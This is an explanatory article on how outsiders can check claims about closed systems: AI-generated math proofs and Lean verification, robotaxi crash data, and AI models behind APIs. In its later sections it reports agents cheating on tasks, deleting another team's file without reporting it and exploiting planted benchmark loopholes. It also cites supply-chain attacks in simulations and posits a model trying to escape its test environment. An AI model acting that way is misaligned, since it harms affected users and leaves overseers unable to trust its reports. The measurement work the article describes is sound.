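Proofs without Lean code need specialists to read them, which is slow and less certain. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others, so OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers, a number that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

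Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 per cent, is a poor estimate of the error rate, because specialists had hardly begun reading and all three withdrawals came from a single mistake. Other manuscripts are linked in the same way. One is a 62-page proof concerning Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a single algorithm could tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a serious error in either would invalidate it.

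### What a person still has to check

About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. But Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code, so a person has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians wanted proved.

Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Lean would still accept it as well-formed.

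People would notice that mistake, because nobody could then prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, the code might state a theorem about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so almost any claim about all of them is true, and Lean would correctly accept a proof from which mathematicians would learn nothing.

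Sometimes the code was never meant to cover the main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper may assume that the check covers the main theorem.

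The same gap appeared on a smaller scale in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the ordinary one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such exotic spheres, but people have to read the manuscripts to check that broader result.

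A statement is easier to check when it needs fewer new definitions. The most striking result in the October release was about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a specialist can read it in a few minutes. An outsider has also repeated the computer check.

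The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem, in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition will often make a true theorem false and therefore unprovable, but an error that made the theorem easier to prove would go undetected.

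Checking a proof also requires a computer that can run the code. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at it. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Although the files were open to inspection, he needed the company's help to check them. Lean's kernel can also have faults, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026.

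Outsiders can deal with all these problems without access to the model, by reading the statements, comparing them with the papers and renting a large computer. As of 12 November, nobody had done this systematically for the OpenAI release, although Xena saw no reason to expect the proofs to fail.

### Whether the model found the proofs itself

Lean can show that a theorem is true, but not that an AI model proved it. A human mathematician could in principle have supplied the crucial idea, much as a person can teleoperate a robot that appears to act on its own. OpenAI published ten results in August, and a company statement said that humans had used the model that produced the arguments to turn them into manuscripts. The newsletter thezvi quoted the statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

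The size of the October release makes secret human authorship very hard to believe. No group of mathematicians has ever settled more than 200 open problems across most areas of mathematics in a few weeks, and any group that could would have little reason to credit a machine. The claim that the model can solve important open problems therefore holds up. The evidence that it produced any particular manuscript without help is weaker, because a reader can't tell whether a person chose the approach, corrected a mistake or did nothing.

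In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Logs of each run would confirm or refute this claim, but OpenAI holds them.

### A success rate of about 9 per cent

OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3 per cent. Counting only full solutions, of which there are about 234, lowers the rate to 5.9 per cent.

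Outsiders can check how many problems were solved by going through the manuscripts, but they have only OpenAI's word for how many were tried. If the company had tried 8,000, the published files would look the same and the success rate would be 4.7 per cent. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45 per cent. Both figures could be accurate, because a company can raise its success rate by choosing easier problems. Mathematicians would need the full list of problems to judge how hard they were.

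The success rate also depends on how many attempts the model had at each problem. If the company let the model try each problem ten times, a 9 per cent success rate per problem could reflect a rate of only about 1 per cent per attempt. The phrase "a single prompt" does not rule this out, since a company can send the same prompt again after a failure and publish the run that worked.

Cost figures have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. But that figure covers only successful results, and the failures also used computing. If the model used three hours on each of 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 problems on which it made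 progress. The average is also a poor guide to the computing used for the zeta function proof, which OpenAI said had not come from its standard procedure.

Even when the company states a cost outright, readers may get conflicting accounts of it. In August, OpenAI said that the tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for model use) needed to solve its ten problems would cost roughly $2,000. As thezvi quotes the statement, $2,000 appears to be the total for all ten, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood it as the cost of each. The readings differ by a factor of ten, and an outsider without billing records cannot tell which is right.

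Mathematicians had asked for this kind of information before the October release. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, surveyed the profession and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. OpenAI said it had drawn on the recommendations, but it met them only in part.

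| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI had published by 10 October |
|---|---|
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A chain of thought for each result, at least in summary | Summaries for the same ten |
| The time taken and estimated cost of each result | An average for all results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
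| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was harsher in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), where he complained that readers knew nothing about the procedure, the model's design or its failure rate. He overstates the point about the failure rate, because OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted. He is right that the proofs don't reveal the design. A general reasoner and a system built narrowly around Lean could produce the same file, but they would have very different prospects outside mathematics.

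AGMAI preferred that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Short of that, an outside body can choose the problems itself, which sets the number of problems against which successes are counted. The research group Epoch AI maintains a set of unsolved problems for this purpose, and *About FrontierMath* describes it as providing "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. A company cannot quietly drop its failures, because unsolved problems remain on the public list. But the list does not limit the number of attempts, so a company can still make a thousand and report only the one that succeeded.

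### Claude Mythos Preview and flaws in software

Anthropic gave one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. A few days before OpenAI's August results, Anthropic reported that it had used the model to find weaknesses in cryptography. According to Willison, the company spent $100,000 on tokens and instructed the model in its prompts not to look for "low hanging fruit".

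Once a company discloses a weakness of this kind, other people can confirm it without using the model, as they can with a proof. A security researcher can test a reported flaw in a published program by running the affected version on the input described in the report and checking whether it crashes or lets the researcher take control. The program's maintainers can do the same and then trace the fault to a line of code. A cryptographer can check a reported weakness in a cipher by working through the attack on paper, counting the steps it needs and running it against a smaller version of the cipher.

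Organisations with access can learn more than the public because they can run the model on their own code and count how many of its reports describe real flaws. If 150 out of 200 reports are genuine, a quarter are false alarms, but an outsider who sees only the 150 cannot work out that rate. Each organisation's results apply only to its own code and its own use of the model. Readers also have to consider whether an organisation would lose access by publishing an unflattering figure.

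A disclosed flaw does not show that the restricted model was needed to find it. A sceptic can test this by giving the same code to a publicly available model, but the result depends heavily on how much code the sceptic supplies. Spotting a flaw in a 20-line function that someone has already picked out is far easier than searching a million lines that may contain none. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and the same budget. It would also include programs with the flaw repaired, to measure how often each model raises a false alarm. If the public model did as well, the flaw would still be real, but there would be much less support for the claim that the restricted model was unusually capable.

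### Committing to a finding without revealing it

Publishing the evidence for an unrepaired security flaw also shows attackers how to use it, so the finder, unlike a mathematician with a proof, normally stays silent until the maintainers have released a repair. Until then, the public cannot check a company's claim that its model has found a thousand serious flaws.

A cryptographic hash offers a partial solution. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same string, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string, or to find two texts with the same string.

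The company writes its report on the flaw but publishes only the report's hash. Months later, after the maintainers have repaired the program, the company publishes the report. Anyone can then hash the report and compare the result with the published hash. If they match, the company had that exact text when it published the hash. The date is trustworthy only if the hash is stored somewhere the company cannot quietly edit, such as an independent archive.

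An attacker could guess the contents of a short report. If there were ten million plausible sentences of the form "there is a flaw in this function of this program", a computer that tried a million a second would get through them all in ten seconds. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the report before hashing it, and revealing the string along with the report.

A matching hash proves that the text existed by a certain date, but not that the text is true, that the flaw is serious or that an AI model rather than an employee found it. Before the company reveals the report, the hash proves even less, because readers cannot tell from it whether the text describes an attack at all. A company could also publish 100 hashes and reveal only the 20 reports that turned out well. Readers could count the 80 unrevealed reports only if all the hashes were public from the start.

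The same method could make a success rate easier to check. A company could publish a hash of its complete list of problems before starting work, and release the list with the results. Outsiders would then know that it had not removed failures from the list afterwards. They would still need some assurance that it had not published hashes of several lists and released only the one with the best results, and that it had not already tried the problems in private.

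### Why good outputs do not show that a model is safe

A published proof or a confirmed software flaw is strong evidence of ability, but safety usually depends on what a model will not do, such as help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The outputs a company chooses to publish provide almost no evidence about that. The 722 manuscripts contain no help with crime, but nobody had asked the model for any. Treating them as 722 clean trials and applying the rule of three would give a meaningless bound on how often the model would help with crime.

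In security, a good output can count against safety. A model that finds a real weakness in a widely used cipher could also find one for an attacker, unless safeguards prevent it. To judge whether those safeguards work, an evaluator needs information about refusals, filters and who the users are, none of which appears in the report on the weakness.

A published output does not record how the model behaved while producing it. Suppose a model, halfway through a long proof, tried to escape its test environment to get more computing power, then resumed the proof. The proof checker Lean would still accept a correct proof, and only someone with the logs of the run could discover the attempt.

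## Self-driving cars whose crash records the company holds

Anyone in Austin or San Francisco can watch a driverless taxi from the pavement or pay to ride in one, so it is easy to check claims that the cars sometimes behave in a certain way. In September 2026 a petitioner asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones, and sent links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the agency began evaluating the petition in October. Videos, if genuine, could prove that the cars sometimes speed past schools, but measuring how often they do so would require the driving logs, which Tesla holds.

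### What a crash rate needs

To check a company's claim that its self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, an evaluator needs the number of times the cars crashed, the number of miles they drove, and the crash rate for people driving in similar conditions. The same definition of a crash must apply to the cars and the human drivers.

Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee as a safety monitor. It reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla puts the human rate at one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so its robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often as people. Fortune also used a baseline of one crash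 every 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA, by which the robotaxis seemed to crash more than eight times as often.

The second baseline is probably in the wrong unit. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, explains the problem in its methodology notes. US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, while Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash per 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 304,000 miles. A robotaxi company counts crashes per mile driven by its own vehicles, so the crashed-vehicle figure is the fair comparison. Using it reduces Tesla's multiple from more than eight to about five.

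The definition of a crash can matter even more. Robotaxi companies have to report minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimated that a typical driver would have reported only 22 per cent of them. If the same were true of Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would count, compared with 2.6 for human drivers over the same distance. Tesla's apparent crash rate would then fall from eight times the human rate to about the same. These are far too few crashes to estimate Tesla's real rate, and the share that drivers would have reported might be higher because NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes by the time of Tesla's.

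A company can avoid mismatched definitions by building the baseline from its own vehicles. Tesla does this for its supervised driver-assistance system, using the same onboard data to compare it with manually driven Teslas. But drivers may use the system mostly where driving is easy, and outsiders don't have the records to check. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA about "serious statistical problems" with Tesla's safety data.

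### The RAND calculation

Death rates are especially hard to measure because deaths are rare per mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers do.

The human rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The 3/n rule, solved for n, gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher:

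n ≈ 3/p = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would fail the test 95 per cent of the time. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the evaluator would need to count roughly 96 deaths.

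The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that someone records every death. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out, in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that it also assumes neither the car nor its use changes. A software update or an expansion into a city with snow breaks this last assumption. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, but even at five million, it would need more than a year to collect 275 million miles on one version of its software. Miles from older versions are still useful if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the company's internal tests and simulations.

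Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Once a large fleet is on the road, injuries are much easier to study than deaths. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where it operates. A fleet could show that it was no worse than that by driving only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

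### The federal crash-reporting order

Most public counts of robotaxi crashes come from reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in June 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly. Companies that file late, incomplete or false reports can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about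 $139 million for a related series of violations.

The amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. It replaced a one-day deadline with the five-day one, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. It also introduced a $1,000 threshold for property damage in driverless crashes. A company still has to report damage below that amount if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or if it struck another vehicle or object. The crashes that companies no longer have to report are therefore mostly minor ones in which someone else hits the robotaxi. A company's reported total could have fallen in the summer of 2025 even if its cars drove as before.

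The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. NHTSA has announced plans to propose a permanent version, according to Mondaq. In a filing from about May 2026, the Department of Transportation still treated the 2025 amendment as current.

The order does not require companies to report their mileage. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a driver would probably have reported to the police. It could not calculate a crash rate for either robotaxi company because only Waymo had published how far it had driven without a human driver. The crash records also needed a lot of cleaning, including the removal of hundreds of duplicates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

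### Waymo's published miles and crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its mileage for each area and the federal report number of every crash in its analysis, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, excluding motorways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it gives more weight to human crashes where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

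| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports. The intervals use the standard Poisson method for rare events and treat the human crash rate as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. The adjustment for unreported injuries could be one source of error, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

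Another possible objection is that robotaxis have fewer people inside to hurt because they often travel empty. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, especially because the airbag comparison doesn't rely on the adjustment for unreported injuries.

The results are weaker evidence about Waymo's newest software, because they combine every version it has used. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to the 183, too few to notice in the total. Waymo says it evaluates each version before release using its own safety framework and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. The public crash data cannot confirm that it did so properly, which is a process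 claim.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes that no deaths occur over those miles and that the software doesn't change.

Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo's own study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks. Peer reviewers can criticise the choice of baseline, but they do not normally audit a company's mileage records.

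The IIHS study provides an outside check on part of this work. Its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. The same Poisson method gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75 per cent for that reduction. They also found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's latest figure.

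The two analyses differ much more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap may arise because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. Waymo's extra weight on dense districts may also contribute, because it raises the crash rate for human drivers.

IIHS has some ties to Waymo. Waymo's website, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", quotes the institute's chief research officer, David Zuby, praising the company's transparency. More importantly, IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures. If Waymo had overstated its miles, both analyses would make its cars look safer than they are.

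Safety can also be measured by counting insurance claims, which injured people and other drivers can file without waiting for Waymo to report a crash. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, that found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reduction was 90 per cent compared with people driving recent models, which suggests that newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. Swiss Re can check the claims, but Waymo still supplies the mileage needed to calculate the claim rate.

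### Tesla's withheld narratives

The federal order lets companies ask to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of what happened. For almost a year, Tesla withheld the written account of every robotaxi crash, while Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

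In May 2026 Tesla made public 17 accounts of crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. In six, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In another six, the Tesla hit a fixed object or a parked vehicle while its software was driving, including a metal chain, an electricity pole and a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street. An SUV ran into the back of a Tesla moving forward at 2 miles an hour, and the safety monitor later sought medical attention. One crash involved a dog, and another involved a car reversing the wrong way in a car park.

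The remaining two crashes happened after the software got stuck and a remote operator took control. One operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and the other drove into a construction barricade. Readers given only a count of 17 crashes would not have known about this problem. They also would not have known that other people caused many of the crashes, so the secrecy probably made Tesla's software look worse than it was.

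A safety monitor was on board in all 17 cases, so they are weak evidence about cars without one. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The word "notable" may exclude crashes that Tesla considered minor. Even if there were no crashes at all, a human driver who averaged one minor collision per 229,000 miles, Tesla's own baseline, would have a 19 per cent chance of driving that far without one.

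Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, showed stronger results. It covered 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities with no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to the Chinese technology news site DoNews (*特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*, 2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. If that is right, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the result depends on Tesla's mileage figure, its estimate for human drivers and what it counts as an injury.

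According to a federal report, a Tesla robotaxi with two riders hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles an hour in September 2026, and one rider said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists it as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may have left the crash out of its injury count because a monitor was on board or because the injury was only alleged. Waymo's analysis includes alleged injuries, so the two companies' counts may not be comparable.

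On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised trips or testing before the service opened. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 1,000 cars in October. For a fleet of that size to go from 3.1 million to 10 million miles in 45 days, each car would have to drive about 150 miles a day. That is possible for a taxi, so the calculation does not show whether Tesla included supervised or testing miles.

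The distinction also affects the crash rate. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months after the launch of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals in its production form. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the eight crashes happened during driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, while the two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds with a test driver. If Tesla includes test miles in its total, it should also include test crashes.

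NHTSA can ask for information that the public never sees. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that the agency asked Tesla about the size of its robotaxi fleet in July 2025 and that Tesla's answer was confidential. The agency later sent 21 questions about the Cybercab. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public reply contained no information. NHTSA may therefore be able to check claims about these cars that nobody outside the agency and the company can.

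### Cruise and the end of the video

Regulators can also be misled. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

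Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging. It learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

The first part of the video could support a fairly favourable account of the crash, in which a human driver caused an emergency and the robotaxi braked hard. The rest showed a separate failure, in which the car moved off with a person trapped beneath it. Engineers who later investigated for Cruise found that the car's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying put.

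A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but internet problems had interrupted it and nobody had described the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

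Cruise's omission of the dragging from its report would not have changed its crash count, because the collision was one crash with a serious injury either way. A regulator that checked only crash rates could have missed the failure. Establishing what the car had done required the original recording.

### The case for confidentiality

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) is a letter to NHTSA about data on eight reported incidents. Tesla argued that publication would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing what its software can do, what data its vehicles record and send, and how it investigates incidents. Electrek reports that Tesla also said competitors could use its crash data to judge its progress.

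The argument is reasonable for raw sensor data and internal engineering reports but much weaker for short crash accounts. Tesla's 17 accounts are a few sentences each, and a competitor learns little from the fact that a car scraped a trailer hitch. NHTSA already allows companies to black out specific words that would reveal a trade secret. It refuses confidentiality for most other fields because police reports and public crash databases routinely contain similar information.

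In September 2026 Electrek reported that Tesla still withheld 99.9 per cent of the written accounts of crashes involving its driver-assistance systems, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none.

Tesla announces its total mileage at milestones and Waymo publishes its mileage by city, although mileage can be commercially sensitive because it shows how quickly a service is growing. NHTSA could require every company to report monthly miles for each city and software version, and to separate driverless trips from supervised ones. This would give outsiders the mileage they lack for calculating crash rates, without exposing any code. NHTSA could then check a sample of the reported miles and crash accounts against the original logs and videos without making them public.

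## AI models reachable only through an API

Companies sell access to many of their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model on the company's servers and receive text back. API testers know how many trials they ran because they send the requests themselves, whereas people who study robotaxis from crash reports often don't know how far the cars drove. It is much harder for API testers to know what they have tested, because the model is only one of several components that shape each reply.

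### What happens between a request and a reply

If a tester sends a model 1,000 differently worded requests for help with hacking and never gets any help, the rule of three suggests that such requests probably succeed less than 3 times in 1,000. But that rate describes the whole system behind the API, including any filters, rather than the model alone.

The company may add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the tester cannot see, before the tester's input. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt for users of the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Tests run the week before any of these incidents would have been poor evidence of how Grok behaved for users during it.

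Filters may also block a request before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the tester. If a filter stopped all 1,000 requests, the result is good evidence about the product but no evidence about the model, which the company's own staff may use without the filter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes gets filters switched off for this reason. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. However, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that tests without safeguards do not reflect performance in public use.

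A router may then choose which model or server handles the request. If it sent 100 of the 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the clean record shows only that the smaller model's failure rate is below about 3 in 100, and the tester cannot tell that the requests were split. Routing errors can also happen by accident, and they were among the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's replies at Anthropic in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went unnoticed for weeks, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

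The system can also change during the test. Many providers let customers request a fixed version of a model, but customers have to trust that it stays fixed. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve a particular model) at 10 providers for more than four months. They detected about one change per endpoint every five and a half months at Fireworks, and one every 14 months at Chutes. A change might be new weights, a new system prompt or just different hardware.

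A company may summarise a model's chain of thought or hide it altogether. Testers then have less evidence for judging whether an action was a mistake or a deliberate trick, and whether the model recognised the test. AISI looks for cheating with an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but still treats the number of cases it finds as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. A tester who sees only the actions will probably miss more.

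### Public tests of cheating and guessing

These problems mostly affect claims about "the model". An API is a good way to measure how often the product customers receive shows a given behavior under stated conditions.

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 tests measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, cheat on ordinary work. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

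OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that wide, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in one out of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8 per cent. Someone whose work resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the average suggests.

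Anyone with API accounts can write similar scenarios and check whether the same models do better. They cannot repeat Gray Swan's exact test, because the company keeps its scenarios private to prevent developers from training on them. By contrast, Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, released all the environments and the records of the agents' runs. He had planted loopholes in Terminal Bench, a widely used set of coding and command-line tasks, so that a program can automatically detect when an agent exploits one. Outsiders can rerun that test exactly, but developers can also train future models on it, and agents may find loopholes that he did not plant.

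Other evaluators who count cheating have to decide what each agent was doing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used human reviewers to confirm the cases its software found. This guards against false accusations, but any cheating the software missed still goes uncounted. NIST therefore describes its figures as detections by its current tool rather than "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

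A model's cheating rate is weak evidence about other hazards or other versions of the model. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, but were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, more than three times the rate of Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

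The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index", from November 2026, put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59 per cent. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1", from a month earlier, reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

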